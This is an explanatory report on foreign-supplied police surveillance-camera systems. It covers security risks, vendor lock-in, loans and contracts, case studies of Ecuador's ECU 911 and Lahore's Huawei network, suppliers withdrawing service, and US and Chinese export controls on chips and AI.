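Russia's reaction to Khamenei's death suggests that its security services took the Tehran reports seriously. They shut down parts of the camera system that protects Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, according to two people quoted in *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. One of them said the system came back on only after engineers had searched it and tried to seal it off from the internet. This system is separate from the nearly 300,000 cameras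 that watch the rest of Moscow, where the same precaution would be much harder.

### Would Iranian-made cameras have been safer?

Abbasi thought Tehran should rely less on imported technology and favor traffic cameras made in Iran. His argument is strongest where the supplier or its home state is the threat. A domestic maker has no engineers abroad with maintenance accounts, and no foreign government can order it to hand over data. But nobody has published evidence that a supplier helped Israel in Tehran, and China and Russia, the home states of Iran's main known suppliers, had no obvious reason to help Israel. The reported intruder was an outsider, as in the theft of the African Union's footage.

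A foreign supplier affects the risk from outsiders mainly through how secure its products are and whether the buyer can get security updates. Sanctions can make those updates harder to get. Kang and Mednick report that Iran has difficulty getting up-to-date hardware and software, and that it often uses older systems and pirated copies of Windows. Pirated software may not receive the maker's updates, and a company that has left the market has little reason to help a former customer. However, Iran's Chinese suppliers could still have provided updates, and many owners leave known flaws unfixed even when an update is available. No published account traces the Tehran breach to a missing update, whether because of sanctions or neglect.

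Domestic production would free Iran from some of these restrictions only if the products didn't depend on foreign technology. Mahamad names three Iranian face-recognition companies but says they largely use Chinese systems. In 2019 the security researcher Paul Marrapese discovered serious flaws that affected millions of internet-connected devices, including doorbells, baby monitors and security cameras, from dozens of different brands. A small number of Chinese manufacturers had built them with shared software, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. A camera with an Iranian label and the same software would also have these flaws, and the Iranian company might be slower to learn of the fix.

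A truly Iranian design would attract fewer casual hackers because it would be rare. Hikvision and Dahua together account for about 36% of the global camera market, according to figures that INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, cites from a maker of surveillance-design software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one of their products can use it in many countries. Rarity would be little protection from an intelligence service willing to spend years on one city. Fewer independent researchers would look for flaws in a rare model, and its maker would have a smaller staff to find and repair them.

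A camera's country of origin does not protect it from the people who run it, either. Marrapese told the Associated Press that a single disloyal insider can compromise even a government network with no internet connection. Abbasi also proposed that Iran's civil-defence units test any traffic equipment that connects to the internet, and an Iranian camera would need that test as much as a Chinese one.

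## Why is it hard to change supplier?

A police force that distrusts its cameras, or resents the bill for maintaining them, can in principle buy from another company. But it may face vendor lock-in, where changing supplier costs so much that the buyer stays with its current one on worse terms. Switching can be expensive because of the equipment, the contracts, the staff who know the system, or the loan that paid for it.

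### Cameras, archives and face templates

A camera from one company works with another company's video management software only if both use the same commands and formats. Some makers keep theirs secret, an arrangement engineers call a closed protocol. In 2008 the camera makers Axis, Bosch and Sony founded ONVIF, an industry body that publishes a common standard. Software that follows it can find a camera on the network, list its video streams, receive one of them, and turn or zoom the camera. A city that requires ONVIF when it buys can later replace the software and servers while keeping its cameras, poles and cables.

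ONVIF's standard covers only part of what a police system does. It is divided into profiles for different functions, so a camera that supports the profile for live video may not support the one for analytics. Even the analytics profile only sets out how a camera reports what it has detected, such as a face or a number plate, and a maker can keep its most advanced functions outside the standard. Makers also run the conformity tests themselves. Some cameras find faces and crop them from the picture before sending them on. If the recognition software expects those cropped faces, police who switch to another maker's cameras would need extra servers to find the faces in ordinary video.

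International standards cover the exchange of face photographs, but face templates have no equivalent of ONVIF, so a new supplier's software has to recompute every template on the watchlist from the original photographs. This takes little time, since one computer spending a tenth of a second on each photograph could process a million in 28 hours. But the police can't replace a template if they have deleted the photograph, and they also have to test a new alert threshold.

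The video archive need not prevent a change of supplier. New software may not open the old recordings, but the police can run both systems until the old footage is due for deletion. If they keep footage for 30 days, they pay for two systems for a month. In Belgrade, where Huawei put the limit at a year, they might pay for both for much longer.

### Contracts and source code

A contract can tie the buyer to a supplier even when the equipment follows open standards. It may give the supplier the sole right to maintain the system, or cancel the warranty if anyone else opens a server. Software licences often cover a fixed number of cameras for a fixed time, so the buyer must return to the same company to add a camera or keep the software running. When the terms are secret, rival companies can't easily prepare a better offer, and a new government may struggle to find out what its predecessor agreed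 to.

A common remedy is to tender maintenance separately, as Surat does. Any experienced firm can bid to repair the cameras and run the servers, which holds down the price of ordinary work. But Surat's contractor still needs software fixes from Hikvision, and competition among repair firms doesn't limit what a manufacturer can charge for them.

The buyer can also demand the source code, the form of a program that programmers can read and change, but the code is of little use without people who know how to work on it. Ecuador demanded the code for ECU 911, its national network of emergency call centres and street cameras, which runs on software written by the Chinese state company CEIEC. *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad* (Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, 2023) draws on interviews with five current and former officials. A former ECU 911 director said that CEIEC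 had handed over the code and that Ecuador could in principle have developed it further. But a serving official said that Ecuador's technicians never changed it themselves, and that CEIEC's staff made the changes at the Ecuadorians' request and under their supervision.

### Staff who know one system

A small group of Ecuadorian technicians trained in China to operate the system, but not to alter it, and then taught their colleagues at home. Ecuadorian companies had little part in building the technology, and CEIEC provided technical support when something broke. Support from the engineers who built a system is an advantage, but local staff get less practice if outsiders do the difficult repairs.

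Teaching operators to use a different program is fairly cheap. ECU 911 spent $22.3 million on staff in 2024, according to its annual report, *Informe preliminar rendicion de cuentas planta central 2024* (2025), so a week's training for every employee would take up about $430,000 in wages. It is much harder to replace the few engineers who know how the databases, network and software fit together, because they may all work for the supplier.

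A buyer can require the supplier to train local engineers and let them do the repairs from the first year. Malta planned to go further with its Huawei system. Greitens reports that the project's director said Huawei would not operate the equipment or have direct access to it, even for technical support. Someone else would then have to learn to support it. A small country may have few people who can do this, and those it trains can leave for better-paid jobs. Engineers who have spent years on one company's products may also prefer to buy more of them.

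### How much extra can the supplier charge?

Suppose that replacing a city's system would cost $40 million, that the present one has eight years left, and that a rival would maintain a new system for $3 million a year. If the old supplier charges p million a year, the two choices cost:

stay: 8 × p

leave: 40 + 8 × 3

Suppose a city will need its surveillance system for eight more years, switching suppliers would cost $40 million, and a rival charges $3 million a year. The city gains by switching only if its current supplier charges more than $8 million a year, so that supplier can charge up to $5 million a year more than its rival. In general, the limit on the extra annual charge is the cost of switching divided by the number of years left.

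The city would have to pay the $40 million at once but would save the extra charge only year by year. If it borrows at 8% interest, leaving saves money only if the extra charge is more than about $7 million a year. But the new system would still be worth something after eight years. If it lasted ten, a fifth of its value, $8 million, would remain, which, ignoring interest, lowers the limit from $5 million a year to $4 million.

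The same calculation shows the value of a remedy such as ONVIF. If the city can keep its cameras and needs only $12 million of new software and servers, the limit falls from $5 million to $1.5 million a year.

A supplier's advantage is smallest when its equipment wears out. The city then has to buy a new system anyway, and only the cost of changing over, such as retraining staff and running two systems at once, still favours the old supplier. If the maintenance contract replaces a tenth of the cameras each year, the city may never reach that point, because some of its equipment is always nearly new.

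Suppliers may rarely charge as much as the cost of switching would allow. CEIEC used ECU 911 as a showcase when it offered similar systems to Bolivia and Venezuela, so it had a reason to keep Ecuador satisfied. Some buyers pay to leave a supplier for reasons other than price, as Britain and Australia did when they removed Chinese cameras from government buildings. A buyer that can't afford the supplier's price or a replacement can keep running the old system without support, although it will gradually fail.

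### Which loans make it harder to leave?

Officials may feel that they can't leave a supplier until they have paid off the loan for its system. Suppose the city in the example still owes $80 million, which it must repay whatever it does:

stay: 8 × p + 80

leave: 40 + 8 × 3 + 80

The debt adds the same amount to the cost of staying and the cost of switching, so the limit on the extra charge is still $5 million a year. A large debt can indirectly raise this limit by making new loans more expensive. If the city had to borrow the $40 million at 12% instead of 8%, the limit would rise from about $7 million to $8 million a year.

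Other loan terms raise the limit directly, most clearly a clause that lets the lender demand the whole debt at once if the buyer ends the supplier's contract. Suppose the city owes $60 million at 2% interest, repayable in equal instalments over eight years, and would pay 8% for any other loan. Losing the cheap loan would cost it about $13 million in today's money, so the clause would raise the limit from about $7 million to $9.2 million a year.

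A fee for early repayment also makes it more expensive to change supplier. So does a cross-default clause that covers the supplier's contract, under which breaking that contract counts as breaking other agreements too. A lender might also offer cheap credit for the next phase only if the same company builds it. Collateral, the property or income that secures a loan, affects the cost of leaving only if leaving the supplier counts as a default.

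A tied loan, which the borrower must spend with a particular company or in the lender's country, does most of its harm before the buyer has a system to replace. The supplier sets the first price with little or no competition, and maintenance prices later start from that price. *The Role of Safe Cities in Increasing Public Safety* (Anwar, Waqar et al., 2021) reports that in 2011 China lent Pakistan $124 million on below-market terms to buy a Huawei system for Islamabad. Pakistan's Supreme Court annulled the contract in 2012 because the government had signed it without competitive bidding, but Huawei eventually built the system. Competition at the start doesn't remove the problem. Huawei had to bid for its $84.7 million contract in Lahore, and the city later had a price dispute with it.

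In 2010, China Eximbank lent Nigeria $399.5 million for a $470 million police communications and camera project that the Chinese company ZTE built. According to Nigeria's Debt Management Office, the country's Chinese loans carry 2.5% interest over 20 years, with no repayment of the principal for the first seven. Many of the cameras stopped working within a few years, but Nigeria still had to repay the loan. The debt didn't prevent it from hiring another company, but taxpayers would then have paid for two systems.

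A first contract can also lead to others. According to China Observers, companies such as Huawei and ZTE have positioned themselves to win later contracts for network upgrades in Africa, which makes the buyers more dependent on Chinese technology. The company that built a network can upgrade it cheaply, while a rival may have to replace much of it.

To avoid a loan tied to one supplier, a government with good credit can borrow elsewhere and then invite bids from any company. Other governments may find that only the tied loan is cheap, or that nobody else will lend to them.

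### Ecuador's ECU 911

Ecuador was short of lenders when it planned ECU 911, because it had defaulted on part of its foreign debt in 2008. That year a commission of officials began studying camera and emergency systems in China, Britain, the United States and elsewhere. After they visited the system Beijing had used for the Olympic Games, China offered to finance a similar system on condition that CEIEC built it. Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, opened the first centre in February 2012, and by 2016 the network had 16 centres and about 4,600 cameras. Most of the technology was Chinese, though the data storage came from the American company HP.

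The loan was for $240 million, according to *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911*, an entry in the database of Chinese lending kept by AidData, an American research group. AidData thinks the loan was probably part of a larger one from the China Development Bank, a state bank, and so assigns it the larger loan's terms of 7.159% interest over eight years. At that rate, Ecuador benefited more from access to money than from the price of the loan. As security, Ecuador's state oil company had to sell at least 72,000 barrels a day to PetroChina, which paid the proceeds into an account at the lending bank. The account had to hold at least 130% of the next quarterly repayment. These terms protected the bank against a missed payment, but none that AidData lists linked repayment to CEIEC's maintenance contract.

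In April 2019 The New York Times reported that the footage went to Ecuador's domestic intelligence agency as well as to the police. IAPP's summary of the investigation, *Chinese technology aids surveillance worldwide*, adds that the agency had a reputation for violence against political opponents. The same month Lenín Moreno, Correa's successor and by then his bitter political enemy, said that the previous government had used ECU 911 for espionage, according to Global Voices' *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* (2022). An intelligence official told Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane that the agency had access but rarely used the video, and relied on the American program IBM Watson for its daily analysis. Moreno and the official each had an interest in their own version, but both agree that the agency could see the footage. A new supplier would not have ended that access,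 because the Ecuadorian state had given it to its own agency.

ECU 911 did not renew CEIEC's technical support when it ended in December 2018. Officials considered the new price unreasonable and believed the company had raised it arbitrarily. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane infer that CEIEC was trying to profit from Ecuador's dependence on its software. Their evidence is an account from one official on the buyer's side, which includes no figures. By AidData's dates, Ecuador still had a year of loan repayments to make when support ended, so the debt did not stop it from letting the support contract lapse.

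In November 2020 the United States sanctioned CEIEC for its work for Venezuela's government. Ecuador uses the US dollar, which made a new agreement even harder to reach. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane concluded that modernising ECU 911 without CEIEC would mean replacing all the equipment, which was possible but extremely expensive. Instead, Ecuador kept the old system running.

Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) attributes the difficulty of changing supplier to closed software. This is hard to reconcile with the former director's statement that Ecuador had the source code, though both could be true if nobody in the country could use the code. The commentary also states, without giving a source, that more than 17% of the cameras became inoperative from 2022. This may be a stronger version of a claim made in 2021 by a member of parliament,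 who said that 17% of the cameras, about 1,000, were past their intended service life. Cameras that old can still work.

ECU 911's own report shows that its system kept running but got little new equipment. At the end of 2024 its platform was available 97.93% of the time, above the target of 96.5%. That figure combines emergency calls, video and a phone app, so it could hide many broken cameras. The network had 5,560 cameras, compared with about 6,400 a few years earlier, though the two counts may not cover the same ones. About three quarters of its $29.2 million in ordinary spending went on staff. It spent none of the $202,650 in that budget for durable equipment, although money for larger purchases could have come from elsewhere.

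Since then, most of ECU 911's growth has come from other organisations' cameras. President Daniel Noboa ordered local governments to give ECU 911 access to their systems and told ECU 911 to introduce real-time recognition of faces and number plates, according to Primicias' *Cámaras de videovigilancia de los municipios serán controladas por el ECU 911*. Primicias estimated in *Unas 50.000 cámaras serán parte del sistema unificado de vigilancia* that the order could bring the unified system to at least 50,000 cameras. By August 2026, about 21,000 cameras from 50 local governments had joined, according to Merizalde's (2026) report for the broadcaster Teleamazonas, *Alrededor de 21 mil cámaras de municipios están interconectadas al ECU 911*. On election day, 29 November 2026, ECU 911 was running more than 6,000 of its own cameras, 1,285 of them near polling places, according to Clavijo (2026)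 in *Más de 6 000 cámaras del ECU 911 vigilan la jornada electoral*.

ECU 911 can add cameras by connecting to other organisations' systems, without making every maker's equipment compatible. Under a resolution it issued in August 2024, organisations that connect their systems must supply user names and technical details for continuous access, according to Primicias' *ECU 911 podrá usar cámaras de vigilancia y drones de privados*. ECU 911's director told parliament in July 2026 that it looks at municipal cameras only on demand, according to Romero Páez's *Cámaras de Segura EP* (2026), but the rules allow continuous access.

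This arrangement avoids the cost of replacing CEIEC's system, but it makes ECU 911 depend on the maintenance of dozens of other systems. In August 2026 the interior ministry took over Quito's municipal camera centre, citing contracts blocked since January and weaknesses in the data centres, according to Teleamazonas' *Ministerio del Interior asume control del centro de cámaras de seguridad* (2026). Quito had earlier installed 119 face-recognition cameras that were meant to work with the police and ECU 911, but Primicias' *Quito instaló 119 cámaras de reconocimiento facial inservibles* called them useless.

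### Does lock-in give the home state political influence?

Many critics of Chinese surveillance exports think that locking governments in to Chinese suppliers gives China influence over them. IRI's *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (2024), from an American organisation that promotes democracy, places the exports among the Chinese Communist Party's tactics for gaining influence abroad. China Observers describes favourable loans as a way to deepen China's long-term influence over infrastructure and markets. Lock-in itself would produce such influence only if a government feared losing its cameras enough to change its position on something else, such as a vote at the United Nations or a military agreement.

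Ecuador is a good test of whether a surveillance system gives China a hold over the buyer's foreign policy, because Ecuador depended on CEIEC most just as its government was turning back towards Washington. In 2018, while CEIEC's engineers were still maintaining ECU 911 and Ecuador still owed money on the loan, Moreno allowed American military operations in the country again. In 2021 his government signed an agreement for a $3.5 billion American loan on condition that Ecuador kept Huawei out of its 5G mobile network. Ecuador had not broken with Beijing, as it joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in 2018. But any hold that ECU 911 gave China was too weak to prevent the decisions that China would have disliked most.

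CEIEC's behaviour also fits a commercial motive better than a political one. The Chinese state owns the company and could have told it to keep the maintenance price low, a cheap way to stay close to an unfriendly president. But the price rose and CEIEC lost the contract. The increase could also have been punishment for Moreno's change of policy. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane infer a commercial motive, but only from one official's account.

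American pressure had more visible effects. The United States used the 5G condition on a loan to shut out a supplier, much as China had used a loan to choose the supplier of ECU 911. American sanctions also made it harder for Ecuador to repair its relationship with CEIEC.

Ecuador alone can't settle the question, and its ECU 911 system could keep running without its supplier. A system that depended on servers in the supplier's country might give that country's government a stronger hold. Influence may also begin before lock-in. Ellis (2018), in *La apalancamiento de Ecuador sobre China*, argues that populist leaders isolated Ecuador from its traditional partners and made deals that benefited themselves and Chinese companies at the country's expense. On this account, the leaders' own choices created the dependence.

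Loan contracts provide a more direct means of political influence than cameras do. Anna Gelpern, an American law professor, and her colleagues examined 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and 24 governments for *How China Lends* (2021). More than 90% let the lender cancel the loan and demand immediate repayment after a significant change of law or policy. Every China Development Bank contract in the sample treated the end of diplomatic relations with China as a default. A government bound by such a clause would risk default if it recognised Taiwan, whether it had spent the loan on cameras or a road.

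## Can a supplier or its government turn the system off?

Lock-in would matter far more politically if a supplier could turn off the buyer's cameras. The fastest way would be a kill switch, but a supplier can also let a software licence expire, withdraw a cloud service or stop repairs. There is good public evidence that suppliers have withdrawn cloud services and stopped maintenance, but no proven case of one using a kill switch against a police camera network.

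### Four ways to stop a system

Engineers with administrator accounts for remote maintenance could shut down the video management software or erase its settings within minutes, without a hidden kill switch. Whoever holds the firmware signing key could send the cameras a file that stops them from starting. The police could recover from an attack on the servers by cutting the outside connection and reloading the software from a backup, if they keep one. Repairing the cameras would take longer because a technician has to visit each pole. If 20 technicians each repaired ten cameras a day, Lahore's 8,000 cameras would take 40 working days.

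A supplier could probably turn off a customer's system only once, because its other customers would hear about it. A company that sells to dozens of countries would lose more business than it could gain from a dispute with one of them. This risk would deter the supplier's home government less, since it might accept those losses during a war or crisis to deprive the other side's police of the system for a few weeks.

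Some locks need no outside connection. In December 2023 a group of Polish security researchers called Dragon Sector reported finding code in trains made by the Polish company Newag that immobilised them after they had stood for some days in a rival firm's workshop. The rival had hired the researchers because trains would not start after it had serviced them. Newag denied putting the code there. If the researchers are right, a buyer could disconnect a system from all outside networks and it could still stop working when another firm tried to repair it.

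A buyer gets more warning when a licence expires. Video management software often checks a licence key with an end date. After that date the software may refuse new cameras, lose functions such as face recognition, or stop altogether. The buyer can renew early, but only if the supplier will issue a new key and its home state's laws allow it. There is no well-documented case of a supplier using an expiry date against a police force, but an accidental expiry can cause wide disruption. In December 2018 millions of customers of O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan lost mobile data because a certificate, a digital credential with an end date, had expired in software from the Swedish company Ericsson.

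If the footage is in the supplier's cloud, the supplier can close the account in seconds, and the buyer loses whatever it hasn't copied. Lahore's cameras produce about 350 terabytes of video a day, so copying a month of it over a connection of ten gigabits a second would take 97 days. A city that rents such a service therefore needs a long notice period in its contract.

Stopping maintenance is the slowest way to shut a system down. Suppose 2% of a city's working cameras break each month and nobody repairs them. After a year 78% still work, and after three years 48% do. The police can use that time to hire another repair firm, though it may struggle to get parts and software fixes from the maker.

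### Lahore goes half dark

Lahore is the best-documented case of a supplier stopping work. The trouble began in April 2019, when the home department of Punjab, the province whose capital is Lahore, tried to take the Punjab Safe Cities Authority away from the police. The cabinet rejected the attempt in May, and after that the authority struggled to get its money, according to *Half of Lahore no more on Safe City radar* (2020), an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. By January 2020, more than halfway through the financial year, the finance department had released 200 million rupees of the 1.49 billion supplementary grant that the chief minister had approved. It had also not released 266 million rupees meant for Huawei, about 1.6% of the project's cost.

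Huawei stopped maintaining the system on 1 December 2019. By mid-January about 4,000 of the 8,000 cameras were offline, as the authority's chief operating officer, Akbar Nasir Khan, confirmed. They included some around the Lahore High Court, where terrorists had attacked before. The automated traffic fines had almost stopped. The finance secretary disputed the authority's complaint and said that his department had already released a large sum.

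Ordinary wear over six weeks without repairs can't explain why 4,000 cameras were out of order by mid-January. If 2% of cameras broke each month, the city would have lost only about 220. Many were probably out of order before Huawei stopped work, since the authority had been short of money for months. Others may have failed together because they shared a faulty power supply or network switch. Remote sabotage is also conceivable, but the authority's officials did not accuse Huawei of switching cameras off, even when they later accused it of breaking its contract.

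According to ProPakistani, the home department then paid the authority 664.7 million rupees, which was meant to cover three quarters of the financial year. By March the number of broken cameras had fallen to about 2,000. But an official told Ilyas (2020), in *Lahore’s safe city scheme partially blinded by technical glitches*, that the foreign company had raised its service rate by 300%, which taken literally is four times the old price. Nasir Khan said the demand violated the contract.

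The number of broken cameras stayed in the thousands for the next two and a half years, and officials kept changing their explanation:

| Date | Cameras out of order | Main explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | About 4,000 of 8,000 | The finance department had withheld funds, and Huawei had stopped work |
| March 2020 | 2,000 of 8,000 | Huawei had raised its price |
| November 2021 | About 3,000 of 8,000 | Power cuts, according to the authority; bad management, according to insiders |
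| September 2022 | 2,500 of 7,678 | The company was not doing the repairs it owed under the contract |

The approximate figures for the last two dates come from Dawn's *Modern policing project in Punjab losing steam* (2021) and a later Dawn article. In the same month as the later article, the authority's chief operating officer, Kamran Khan, told Ilyas (2022), in *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative*, that about 2,000 cameras were defective. Khan blamed power cuts and weak backup generators in 2021, when he was managing director, and blamed the company in 2022. Both problems may have been real, but as a manager answering for broken cameras, Khan had a reason to prefer causes outside his control.

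Withheld funds best explain the start of the crisis. The dates fit, officials in the police authority said so publicly, and the finance department disputed how much it had given but did not deny that it still had money to release. The fight over control could plausibly have caused the delay, but that claim comes largely from the police side. Power cuts can shut off thousands of cameras for an afternoon, but the cameras should come back on with the electricity unless a surge has damaged them. Staff losses probably slowed the repairs. Nearly 100 trained officers had left by November 2021, and the authority had hired no replacements since 2020.

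The price dispute better explains why the cameras stayed broken after the money arrived. Kamran Khan told Ilyas that a company had signed a five-year agreement to maintain the cameras and then gone back on it. If the agreement fixed the price, Huawei had no right to multiply it. But the authority had failed to pay on time, and a contractor may fairly ask a late-paying customer for more. Lock-in would also have let Huawei ask for more. None of these articles includes Huawei's account or the text of the contract, so outsiders can't tell which side broke it first.

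Almost all of the 1,000 face-recognition cameras were out of action in September 2022. If they had failed at the same rate as the whole network, about 330 would have been. Something they shared must have failed, most likely the servers or the software. An expired licence is one possible cause, but Dawn's 2021 article quoted an official who blamed poor maintenance of the computer equipment.

Huawei agreed to make the repairs in June 2023, three and a half years after it had stopped. Punjab's police chief, Usman Anwar, said its equipment would arrive by cargo ship on 21 June and 6,500 cameras would be working by 14 August, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm to repair PSCA cameras* (2023). He also said the problems with the face-recognition software were over and the system was already running again. Its recovery before the ship arrived supports the view that software or servers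 had failed, rather than the cameras.

During the dispute, the authority sought access to cameras it did not own. In 2022 it had marked 137,000 places in Lahore that private cameras might cover, had connected 51 of the 60 cameras on the ring road and was asking for access to 600 on the metro lines. Private owners' legal and privacy concerns slowed this down. Private cameras were a partial substitute at best, because their owners choose where they point.

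Punjab remained interested in such systems after the quarrel. In August 2026 the chief minister opened a network covering all 41 districts of the province, with cameras meant to identify faces and detect weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *Integrated surveillance reaches all districts* (2026). The article does not name the supplier, so it is unclear who maintains the network.

The Lahore record contains no sign that the Chinese government was involved in the halt. China treats Pakistan as one of its closest partners, and an unpaid bill is an ordinary reason for a contractor to leave. But the dispute would also have been an easy cover for government pressure, because a foreign ministry's request to delay repairs would leave no technical trace.

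### Two companies that left for other reasons

Some suppliers stop serving a customer because of what it does with their product. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts communications, was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) notes that the newspaper had investigated with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The recordings came from phones, not street cameras, but a police force that rents cloud storage for its video would depend on its supplier in the same way.

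On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company had checked The Guardian's story against its own records, such as accounts and internal messages, without reading the customer's files. The records supported parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands.

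Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promises to customers. A cloud company that keeps such promises will usually learn of abuse from outsiders. It could enforce its rules sooner if it read its customers' data, but few police forces would then want to buy from it.

The Israeli military unit had probably saved its archive by the time Microsoft acted. According to The Guardian's sources, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, seven weeks before the cut-off, and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. The unit still lost AI services, and what replaced them is not publicly known. Large cloud companies offer similar storage, so a customer with its own engineers and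 enough warning can move quickly. A city would be much worse off if its supplier closed its account on the day of the announcement.

Sandvine, a Canadian company, also left a customer when it pulled out of Pakistan in 2023. It had supplied the equipment for the internet firewall that Pakistan installed in 2018. American investors had bought Sandvine in 2017, according to the American magazine Inkstick. After Sandvine left, Geedge supplied a new version of the firewall. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) says that this version also used components from the American company Niagara Networks and the French company Thales.

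According to Lantern's summary of the leak, Geedge kept using hardware that Sandvine had left behind. This is plausible because the machines that inspect internet traffic are mostly powerful general-purpose servers that can run another company's software. Sandvine could stop selling updates and support, but the equipment belonged to the customer and stayed in its data centres.

Lantern attributes the exit to American sanctions, but the dates don't fit. In February 2024 the United States put Sandvine on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, over internet censorship in Egypt. The company may have left Pakistan because it expected trouble. The listing did change its later behaviour. In September 2024 Sandvine said it had left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more because of their governments' records, and the United States took it off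 the list the following month.

The change of supplier brought no relief to Pakistan's internet users, since censorship is Geedge's business. Withdrawal is a weak way to stop surveillance if a rival is ready to replace the supplier, though it does end the company's own part in the abuse, and some customers may not find a replacement as capable. Component makers have even less influence. One of them, Niagara, told Amnesty International that "oftentimes we do not know the end customers".

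Lahore's police had a harder time replacing Huawei than either of these customers did, because their equipment hung on poles all over the city. A phone archive can be moved over a cable, and a firewall sits in a few dozen data centres. The authority ended up going back to Huawei despite their quarrel.

### When the home state gives the order

A supplier's government can forbid it to serve a customer, and the effect depends on what the customer has bought. Subscriptions and cloud services can be cut off fastest. In October 2019 the American software company Adobe told customers in Venezuela that it would close their accounts to comply with a sanctions order from President Trump. It reversed course later that month after the US government gave it a licence to continue.

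The order can also come from a third government. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off service to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within about a week. No comparable case involving a police camera system is publicly known, but a city that ran its video management software in an American company's cloud would face the same legal risk.

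Restrictions on hardware usually affect new purchases but not installed equipment. When the US Commerce Department issued guidance in 2026 to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, existing data centres could keep running, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*. A police force under a similar rule could keep using its recognition servers, and would be affected when it needed to replace them or add more.

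The US government has sometimes claimed a much wider power. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required a US licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, including allies, though with easier terms for some (Caixin Global, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Large face-recognition systems often use such chips, so the rule would have given the United States a say in some systems that no American company had sold.

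Governments can also act against suppliers, including foreign ones. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and added Hikvision and Dahua that October over their role in China's repression in Xinjiang. A rule of 29 September 2025 extended the same restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, according to Chinese law professor Cui in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The United States suspended that rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a truce with China.

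These measures did not switch off customers' cameras. Hikvision and Dahua kept selling and found other sources for many parts. Buyers notice the effects gradually, when a replacement server arrives late or a new model uses a weaker chip. American sanctions on CEIEC had a similarly gradual effect in Ecuador.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

Most police camera systems with foreign suppliers depend at least partly on China, so its export rules matter more to these buyers than America's. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or need a licence to export. The proposal appears in an announcement from the commerce ministry (MOFCOM), *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI, in the areas of large models, software agents, computing clusters and information processing.

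According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), from a website that explains AI policy, a model would need a licence under the draft if its developer had used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it, if it had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or if it ranked among the world's ten best in public tests. A typical face-recognition model has thousands of times fewer than two trillion parameters. Newer products that let an officer search video by describing a person in words use larger models, but most of these are probably still below the thresholds.

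Other items in the draft are closer to police work. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, lists technology for recognising people by their voices among those that would need an export licence. The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on China's most sensitive national data. This ban could affect a surveillance company whose software was trained on Chinese police video, depending on how officials classify the video.

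The exemptions are broad. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies, so a finished camera would need no licence even if the technology for designing its chip did. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is also exempt. New open-source releases would need a licence, but exporters would receive it almost automatically.

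China's licensing rules for large models depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. A company could therefore let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, or install a lightweight version on a customer's device, without a licence. It would need a licence to install the full model on a foreign customer's own servers, but would face easier terms if it installed the model in the company's own cloud abroad.

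The draft makes it easier for a state to buy the version of the product that leaves it more dependent. A police force that insisted on running a restricted model in its own data centre would have to wait for Beijing's approval. It could use the model over the internet without that wait, but it would send its data to the supplier and could lose access instantly. The ministry says the draft is meant to prevent misuse and protect national security, and there is no evidence that it had foreign police forces in mind.

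Companies must already register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. This requirement took effect on 16 October and covers deals that were unfinished on that date. Companies must tell the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. Registration gives officials no formal veto, but it gives the Chinese government a record of foreign customers that it could later use to cut some of them off.

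DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedure by 22 October, according to an account linked to state television, cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Token Runner found no final list when it checked on 28 October, and the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, the duty to register remains in force and the proposed bans and licences do not apply.

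Beijing could narrow the exemption for online services. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Such a restriction would affect customers the draft now exempts, and it would take effect faster than any rule about equipment because the supplier would only have to close their accounts.

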